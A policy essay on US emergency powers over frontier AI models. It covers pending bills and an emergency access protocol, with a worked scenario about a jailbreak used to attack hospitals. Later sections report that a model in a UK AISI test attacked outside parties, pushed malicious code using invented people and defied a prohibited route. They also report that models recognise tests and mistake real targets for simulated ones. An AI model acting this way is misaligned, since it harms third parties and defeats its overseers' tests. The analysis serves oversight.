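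The criticism also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June executive order as an involuntary preapproval system presented as a voluntary one.

The arrangement can be defended as voluntary, because the order disclaims any licensing requirement and OpenAI agreed to the delay. Just Security argued that a mandatory scheme would need a basis in statute, and that courts would quickly block one without it. But courts can only block a scheme if someone challenges it, and no judge has ruled on this one because Anthropic negotiated and OpenAI complied.

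Conner is persuasive about the pressure on those two companies. "Licensing" may even be too generous, because applicants for a license normally know which standard to meet and how to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which seems more accurate.

### Favouritism

Keeping the rules secret gives an advantage to the companies that have read them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that the order does not require publication. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) pointed out that the companies that had seen the rules were large, and that open-source developers largely had not seen them. The Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*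 (2026) warned of a loss of public trust. Its signatories included both the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress.

Conner imagines worse cases, such as officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while letting a competitor that the president's family had invested in go ahead. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that nobody outside could tell if it had.

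Favouritism can also happen without bad intent. In June, Anthropic warned that the government's approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). If every model has some jailbreak, officials who treat any jailbreak as an emergency must either stop every launch or choose which companies to stop.

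In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), dated 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it makes that choice. They asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an ability that is too dangerous in itself, and how they treat developers with comparable models consistently. They also asked for the legal basis for any change to a model that officials request under threat of export controls.

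### The case for discretion and secrecy

The administration had security reasons for its June order, as teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported. If officials believed that a foreign military might soon obtain a powerful hacking tool, waiting for a hearing could have meant acting too late to prevent it.

Officials can also make a broader case for discretion. Nobody can list every danger beforehand, and a determined attacker could read a published threshold and stay below it. The evidence may come from a spy whose life depends on secrecy. The financial loss from an unnecessary pause is also easier to accept than the deaths that a mistaken delay could cause.

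When the government refused to release its framework in October, it warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It also argued that its messages naming trusted partners drew on developers' confidential customer lists. That is a good reason to withhold the names, which would show attackers who has the best defensive tools and who lacks them, but not to withhold the steps for appealing a decision. The government also withheld the only record it identified on its legal authority, a draft executive order from May, so outsiders can't check the legal basis for a request.

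Many of the critics accept that the government sometimes has to act first and explain later. The senators acknowledged that officials may have been responding to real concerns in June, and Conner wrote that the action may have been legitimate. They disagree with the administration mainly over how soon officials must justify themselves, and to whom. Judge Rita Lin addressed the extreme case in the *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

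### Two bills to borrow from

Two bills from July 2026 would write emergency powers over AI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. On the public evidence, neither of the summer's emergencies clearly reached that level.

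The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply only after an incident, such as a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Congressman Lieu presents the bill as an answer to both emergencies and complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. But the bill probably would not have covered the June jailbreak, because a person talking a model past its safeguards doesn't fit any of the listed incidents.

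| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to respond before an order | Yes, unless the danger is too imminent | None required |
| Written reasons for the company | A preliminary basis, then a full finding | None required |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No end date |
| If officials miss the deadline for answering a challenge | The order lapses by day 45 | The challenge fails |
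| First court review | After a final order | Apparently at once |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |
| Maximum civil fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. If the danger were too imminent to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, the secretary would have to explain this in writing and offer that chance promptly afterwards. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the order itself would have to describe the danger, along with the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would remove the risk.

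The table applies the bill's deadlines to an order served on 12 June 2026, the date of that letter.

| Step | Latest day | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary notifies Congress | 3 | 15 June |
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 | 22 June |
| Secretary decides, within 30 days of the application | 40 | 22 July |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 | 27 July |
| Final order lapses, unless renewed | 135 | 25 October |

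A provisional order also lapses seven days after the secretary's decision, so applying early can shorten the order. A developer that applied on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 unless a final order replaced it. Each renewal of a final order needs a new finding based on the facts at that time, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. A developer can ask the secretary at any time to lift an order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

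Getting to court takes longer because, with a narrow exception for constitutional claims, no judge may review a provisional order before the secretary issues a final one. If the developer doesn't ask for a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order once the ten days have passed, so a court could step in from about day 11. Asking for a hearing may delay court review until day 40 or later.

Some orders might never reach a judge. The June controls lasted 18 days, and a provisional order of that length could end without a final order for a court to review. The constitutional exception covers challenges to the law itself or to the secretary's authority under it, but it may not cover a complaint that a particular order punished a company for its speech, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won in California. The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so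 the public might never learn the reasons for a 40-day shutdown.

Another clause would make the bill the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop officials from choosing whichever law has the fewest safeguards, but only when they cite that risk. An official who instead cited the risk of diversion to a foreign military could argue that export controls still applied.

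### The Kill Switch Act's faster appeal

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The order stays in force in the meantime. For an order issued on 12 June, the company would have had an answer by 19 June.

The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The text does not require it to wait for the secretary first. But the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and the order would continue indefinitely if the company lost.

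A better law would take the requirement for an answer within a week and early access to a court from one bill, and written reasons and automatic expiry from the other.

### Neither bill lets officials examine the model first

Both bills are about restricting models, and neither clearly gives officials the power to obtain a model and test it before deciding whether to issue an order.

The FRONTIER Act relies on the independent verification organisations it would license. After a serious incident, the Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment from one of them, and could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials. Those materials might include test transcripts, but the department would have no right to run the model itself. The bill sets no deadline for the extra assessment. The requirement applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10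 billion in AI spending over three years.

The AI Kill Switch Act authorizes subpoenas for documents and testimony. Once an order is in force, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how it has run. Officials must then check that the company has complied, which can involve an on-site inspection. But confirming that a model is off reveals little about what it can do. The company keeps the weights, and the bill doesn't specify how long it must preserve them.

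Officials could therefore have to shut a model down or leave it alone before anyone in government had tested the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary might try to make testing by CAISI a condition of lifting an order. CAISI would then get access, but only after a shutdown and under heavy pressure. A short amendment could instead let the secretary order an examination as a milder first step.

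### Prospects in the new Congress

Both bills are still pending, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if they lapse in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Democrats can schedule hearings and votes with those majorities, but they lack the 60 senators usually needed to end debate, and the 290 representatives and 67 senators needed to override a veto if everyone votes. An emergency-powers law will therefore need Republican votes, and probably President Trump's signature. Both bills already have Republican sponsors.

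WilmerHale also expects lawmakers to question CAISI's capacity and independence, and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A developer's lawyers are likely to apply that advice to an emergency access protocol, so clear limits may persuade the developer to sign.

### When access ends

The terms below are illustrative. They adapt the bills' limits on restriction orders to access.

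| Term | Examination access | Operational access |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 10 days | 14 days |
| Renewals | Two, of 10 days each | Two, of 14 days each, then an ordinary contract |
| What a renewal needs | New evidence and a question still open | Evidence that the attack or recovery continues |
| If nobody renews it | Access ends | Access ends after 48 hours' warning to users |

METR and Redwood Research needed six days at OpenAI's offices for their investigation, so ten days should be enough for most first answers. If officials activated the protocol for an event that isn't on its list, the first period could be five days. Each period should start when the developer opens access, because otherwise a slow developer could use up the officials' time.

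A cap on renewals matters because officials rarely want to be responsible for ending access. If a reviewer approved 90% of renewals, access without a cap would last an average of ten 10-day periods, or 100 days. A cap of two renewals would reduce the average to about 27 days. Once the renewals ran out, CAISI could continue under its ordinary testing agreement if the developer consented, or officials could use a legal power.

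To renew access, officials should explain in writing what they have learned, which question remains and why the tests so far haven't answered it. The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, and a protocol needs the same rule. Without it, officials could let access expire on a Friday and activate the protocol again on Monday with the same evidence.

### A technical referee and a route of appeal

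The two sides will disagree about technical matters, such as whether officials could answer their question from logs without testing the model. A neutral referee, who could be the assessor who already rules on disputed triggers, could settle these disagreements within 24 hours. The parties could agree beforehand on a list of three organisations, with the next one stepping in if the first has a conflict of interest.

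Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes something similar in law. He would create an independent agency that could review an acute threat within 72 hours and issue a temporary order. The agency would then have 30 days to justify the order in writing, after independent validation. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring, while a severe threat could justify an emergency order.

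Skeptics doubt that anyone can assess a frontier model in three days. Rasser answers that an emergency reviewer only has to check a specific claim against tests the reviewer has already run. This argument is convincing for a reported jailbreak, where the reviewer has the prompts, but weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has tested, like the research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

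Finding a neutral referee may be harder than defining its duties. Few organisations have the necessary skills and security clearances without also having ties to a leading developer. Rasser suggests several competing evaluators, waiting periods before staff change sides, and public funding instead of industry fees. A protocol could also bar the government and the developer from hiring the referee for other work for a year afterwards.

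The referee should decide only technical questions, because officials can't reasonably give a private body a veto over national security. If officials reject its opinion, the head of the agency should sign the decision and send Congress a copy within three days. The developer could appeal other disputes to a senior official who had no part in the activation and who would have to answer within 48 hours.

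If that official doesn't answer, the disputed access should end. The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite rule, but it covers restriction orders, and a dangerous model may come back into use if one of those ends by default. If access ends by default, officials lose time with the model, but it can stay paused under a separate decision. The developer should keep the model and its logs until the appeal is over, so that a late answer can restore access.

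### Leverage and unequal treatment

Officials who have found a flaw may reasonably ask the developer to fix it, but they should not be able to add a request for different political answers, a cheaper contract or a donation. Conner worries about secret demands over what a model may say, which would be especially hard for the public to detect.

The protocol should require officials to request every change to a model in writing, identify the finding it addresses and name any legal power they might use if the developer refuses. In the first hour, officials could make a request by phone, as long as they send a written version within a day. An inspector general, the independent watchdog inside an agency, could review the requests afterwards.

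To limit favouritism, the government should give every developer, including small companies and those that release open-weight models, the same published terms. When officials find a flaw in one company's model, they should run the same test on comparable models before demanding anything drastic, unless harm is imminent. Officials with a financial interest in the developer or a competitor should take no part.

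### Who pays

The government should pay the developer's direct costs at rates set beforehand. Suppose an activation lasts ten days, with ten engineers each working 12 hours a day at $300 an hour, and the tests use 500 chips 24 hours a day at $3 an hour each. The engineers and the chips would each cost $360,000, for a total of $720,000. Three such activations a year would cost about $2.2 million.

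That is small compared with the harm a serious attack could do, but not compared with CAISI's budget. Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million and its staff at roughly 30. Emergency costs should come from a separate fund, because officials might otherwise avoid activating the protocol late in the financial year. Paying by the day also gives officials a reason to finish sooner.

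A developer that expects a large bill will hesitate to call the government, so the government could pay the developer at first, even if the developer's own model caused the emergency. The government would recover the money only if the developer had hidden an event it had agreed to report.

### A public report and penalties for breach

Within 90 days after access ends, the government should publish a short report. It would cover the trigger, the dates, the access levels, any renewals or disputes, whether officials answered their question, and whether they deleted everything they were required to. Officials could leave out prompts, customers' names and intelligence sources, but should describe what kind of material they left out and why, as the FRONTIER Act requires for published orders.

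False alarms need reports too, because without those reports nobody could work out how often the protocol starts without good reason, or whether officials activate it against one company more than others.

The agreement should cover breaches by either side. If an examiner uses a reduced-safeguard version outside the written question, the developer should be able to suspend that examiner's account at once while the rest of the team keeps working. The referee could then rule within six hours. A serious breach, such as copying weights without permission, should end access at that level until the inspector general has investigated. If the developer misses a deadline without good reason, it could lose reimbursement for its costs during the delay, and Congress could receive notice of the refusal.

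The developer should also be able to leave the agreement with 90 days' notice, though not during an activation. Officials should promise not to threaten a company's contracts or export licences in retaliation for leaving or appealing. A future president could ignore that promise. To make this harder to do quietly, the protocol could require the government to tell Congress within three days of restricting a participating developer's model without first using the protocol.

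## A worked activation: the first 72 hours, and how to rehearse them

The case in the table below is invented. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a developer's monitoring system flags four accounts whose users are bypassing its model's safeguards to write code for attacking hospital networks. The developer has signed a protocol with the illustrative roles and deadlines used so far, and CAISI does the government's testing.

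| Time | Who acts | What they receive | The choice they face | Sign that things are going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Developer's on-call engineer | The attackers' prompts and two hospitals' internet addresses | Phone the government now or investigate first | After an hour, staff are still debating how serious it is |
| Hour 1 | CAISI's duty officer | The developer's call and the prompts | Spend six hours checking, or look for a second source | Nobody at either hospital answers |
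| Hour 3 | Official who can activate the protocol | CAISI's view and a hospital's report | Activate or wait, and which questions to ask | The finding asks for "access" but contains no question |
| Hour 4 | CAISI's testers | Accounts on the public model | Ask for a block, a pause or neither | The developer patches the flaw before anyone has reproduced it |
| Hour 7 | Developer's lawyer | Log entries that match the attack | What the law lets the developer show officials | "No match", with no list of missing records |
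| Hour 12 | CAISI's testers and a security monitor | A reduced-safeguard version in an isolated system | Start testing, or fix the system first | A test machine contacts an outside address |
| Hour 30 | CAISI's testers | The developer's patch | Accept it or keep attacking it | Every test reuses a prompt the engineers already had |
| Hour 72 | CAISI's lead examiner | All the results so far | Recommend ending access, continuing it or restricting the model | The draft leaves out tests that nobody finished |
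| Day 10 | Official who activated the protocol | Any request for renewal | Renew access or let it expire | The request repeats the original question with no new evidence |

### Notice and activation

The engineer can see attack code but doesn't know whether anyone has broken in. The protocol lists this kind of event, so the engineer phones the duty desk after 40 minutes without waiting to find out. By the time the duty officer calls back on the developer's registered number, the engineer has frozen the logs and saved a copy of the model with its safeguards unchanged.

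The developer closes the four accounts because patients are at risk, even though leaving them open would let investigators watch the attackers. This may only slow the attackers, who still have the code and could open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

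At hour 2, one hospital confirms that intruders have locked its patient records. Officials can skip the six-hour check because damage is continuing and two independent sources agree. At hour 3, the named official signs a one-page finding that lists two questions: which hospitals the attackers have targeted through the model, and what the bypass lets them do that they couldn't do with other tools.

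By hour 5, Homeland Security's cyber agency has sent other hospitals the signs of the attack and a temporary defence.

### What the first day can show

The developer searches its logs for the code found at the hospital and has a match by hour 7. Its lawyer decides that the danger to patients allows disclosure. The matching sessions reveal a third hospital that hasn't noticed anything, and the duty desk phones it at once.

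Officials should treat that list of three as provisional. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. In an emergency, a developer can do the quick search on the first day and the wide one over the following weeks.

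CAISI's testers reproduce the bypass on the public model within minutes. At hour 6 they ask in writing for a reduced-safeguard version, and the developer opens a stored one at hour 12. Checking the isolated system takes until hour 14. The testers then have three models try to break into copies of a simulated hospital network. Each attempt takes two hours, the system can run 60 at a time, and the testers finish at hour 20.

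| Model (invented results) | Successful break-ins in 60 attempts | Plausible range for the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Public model with the bypass | 12 | 12–32% |
| Open-weight model | 9 | 8–26% |
| Reduced-safeguard version | 33 | 42–67% |

With the bypass, the public model does about as well as one anybody can download, and 60 attempts are too few to tell the two apart. The reduced-safeguard version does much better, so the remaining safeguards limit what the public model can do even with the bypass. These results favour blocking the technique over shutting the model down, particularly if other hospitals are using the model to find and patch their flaws. An official could still argue for a short pause in case the attackers find a better bypass. Anthropic and the White House had a similar disagreement in June, but here both sides would at least be working from the same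 test results.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Officials ask for a block, and the developer installs one at hour 30. The testers try 300 versions of the bypass against it, and the model refuses every time.

If the block fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%.

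Attackers can make far more than 300 attempts, so a 1% bound isn't very reassuring. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each ten times, the repeats may add little, because a model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again. In the worst case, they effectively have 30 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 10%.

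The calculation assumes repeated draws from one fixed set of prompts, which doesn't hold for attackers who adapt. An attacker reads each refusal, changes the approach and keeps whatever works, so the odds of success on the fiftieth attempt may be very different from the odds on the first. Once a prompt works, the attacker can reuse it or sell it. Clean runs on the testers' own prompts therefore put no upper limit on how often an adaptive attacker will succeed.

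CAISI therefore also has a tester attack the block the way a criminal would. At hour 41 the tester gets through by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. The developer has a stronger block in place by hour 54, and testers working in shifts spend another 48 person-hours trying to get past it without success. The finding should include those hours beside the 300 clean runs, since they are better evidence of how the block would hold up against a determined attacker.

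### Hour 72, review and expiry

At hour 72 the lead examiner sends the official a preliminary finding of two or three pages, after giving the developer an hour to correct errors. In it, the examiner reports that the attackers used the bypass against at least three hospitals, that the bypass gave them little they couldn't have got elsewhere, and that the current block has held so far. The examiner also lists what nobody has tested, such as prompts in other languages, and recommends keeping the model on sale.

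Examination access lasts ten days from the day the developer opened it. On day 8, a fourth hospital reports the same code, which is new evidence on the question about targets. The official renews access to the logs but lets the reduced-safeguard account expire, because the testers have answered the question they needed it for. The developer destroys the key to that copy. The government publishes its report within 90 days after all access ends.

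### Why fast results can mislead

Models increasingly recognise tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to look for signs that it thought it was being tested. In 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers found such signs and linked them to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, testers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

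In earlier work on Anthropic's models, AISI found that making tests more realistic substantially reduced how often the models considered whether they were being tested. In an emergency, testers have unusually good material for realistic tests because they can replay the attackers' real sessions from the logs.

Results also depend on tools and effort, as CAISI found with ChatGPT Agent. A test that fails on the first day may succeed in the second week with better software around the model, so any finding that the model could not do something should state how many hours and what tools the testers had.

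Hurried testers also make mistakes in the test itself. In some runs of UK AISI's July 2026 test, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to the answer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. That result is useful information about the model, but someone who hadn't spotted the error would have misread it as behaviour on a fair task.

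### Too few testers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Rasser estimated that CAISI had roughly 30 staff, while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

Suppose a 72-hour activation needs six people at all times: a lead, three testers, a log analyst and a security monitor. Two teams on 12-hour shifts would use 12 people, or 40% of CAISI's staff, even if everyone there had the right skills. Three teams on eight-hour shifts would use 60%. A second emergency in the same week would leave nobody for routine tests.

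CAISI also has no permanent director, and in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials. Congress could make CAISI more stable by writing it into law and authorising its funding. A House committee advanced a bill to do both in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described.

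HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October. But the institute still pays less than private companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

Even a well-funded evaluator may be unavailable. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A protocol should name a reserve team with its own accounts and clearances. Allied institutes are obvious candidates. Visiting testers would have some shared methods, because the international network of government evaluators, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, finished its first best-practice guidance in July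 (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

### When a test causes the damage

The July incident also shows what can go wrong at a skilled institute even without the pressure of an emergency. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval.

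Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. But the behaviour had started on 25 July and the alarm came on the 28th, so agents had been active for about as long as the hypothetical activation above. AISI had no monitor built to watch the tests as they ran, so it found that general network monitoring had caught the traffic. One agent had also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

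UK AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent. Examiners therefore can't rely on a model's ability to tell a test from the real world to keep it from attacking real targets.

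Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first statement called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely. In October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Newer models behaved much better in the replays. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, but UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The difference matters greatly in an emergency, and until someone establishes which explanation is right, testers should assume that the newest model could also take unsanctioned actions.

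AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. An illustrative containment clause based on the incident could read as follows:

- Examiners run reduced-safeguard versions with no route to the internet. They keep local copies of the software tools that agents need.
- A senior official outside the test team approves any exception in writing, and the exception names each outside address.
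- Before the first run, a second person tries to reach the internet from the test machine and checks that the task has a permitted solution.
- Someone who isn't running the tests watches them live and can stop them all.
- Examiners erase each run's files before the next starts, after saving a copy for the investigation.
- If an agent contacts anything outside, staff stop every run within five minutes, call both duty desks and warn whoever the agent contacted.

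The attempt to reach the internet would have caught a different failure, which Anthropic found in four cases in its own transcripts. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

A sealed network is less realistic, so a model may more easily recognise that it is being tested, and attacks that depend on a live website won't work. Isolation still seems worthwhile in the first 72 hours, because a tired team is badly placed to supervise exceptions. Longer investigations can add outside connections one at a time.

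### Rehearsing the protocol

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a real emergency spend half a day talking through an invented one, without using a model. The exercise tests whether the engineer calls, whether the lawyer finds the right exception, and whether two officials both think they are in charge. The organisers should include people who can say no, such as the developer's general counsel and its insurer. A similar exercise with insurers might have exposed the gaps in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet's war-risk cover years before the 1990 call-up.

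A live drill tests whether the equipment and accounts work. Examiners log in, open the stored reduced-safeguard version in the isolated system and try to answer a question whose answer the organisers already know. The developer could train a model to hide a harmless ability behind a password, as researchers have done to study sandbagging, and see whether the examiners find it. It could also plant fake attack sessions in a copy of the logs. The organisers might stage an unannounced attempt to connect outside the system and time how long the team takes to stop work.

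| Measure | Exercise | Illustrative target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed contacts reached within an hour | Call test | 95% |
| Time from first alert to a signed finding | Tabletop | 3 hours |
| Time from written question to first login on the public model | Live drill | 1 hour |
| Time from written question to first login on the reduced-safeguard version | Live drill | 6 hours |
| Share of planned tests completed in 24 hours | Live drill | 80% |
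| Share of planted log entries found in the first search | Live drill | 90% |
| Time from a planted outside connection to a full stop | Live drill | 5 minutes |

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the process is reliable. After four drills without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 53%. (The 3/*n* approximation is too rough for so few drills.) Live drills are expensive, so two a year may be the most anyone can manage, but a phone call costs almost nothing. A year of weekly calls without a failure would lower the bound for making contact by phone to about 6%. Some of the calls should be on a Saturday night, and each should begin with an agreed phrase that marks it as an exercise.

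In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It held another that September and used the two to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. The playbook was useful because officials change jobs and take their memory of an exercise with them. But both exercises were discussions, so they couldn't test whether examiners could open a model in six hours.

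The electricity industry's experience is closer to an activation. Every two years, North American power companies and officials hold GridEx, a large exercise on cyber and physical attacks. In 2019 its executive session practised the energy secretary's emergency orders, and the organisers recommended better procedures for drafting and communicating them. Congress had created the power to issue these orders four years earlier and nobody had used it, so an exercise was the only way to find the problem. An emergency access protocol will probably also go unused for years, leaving exercises as the only way to find its problems.

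After each exercise, the parties should assign each fault to one named person, who should repeat the failed step within a month. Some faults will be in the protocol itself. For example, if a developer needs 11 hours to open its reduced-safeguard version in two consecutive drills, the parties should either pay for a copy on standby or change the deadline to 11 hours.
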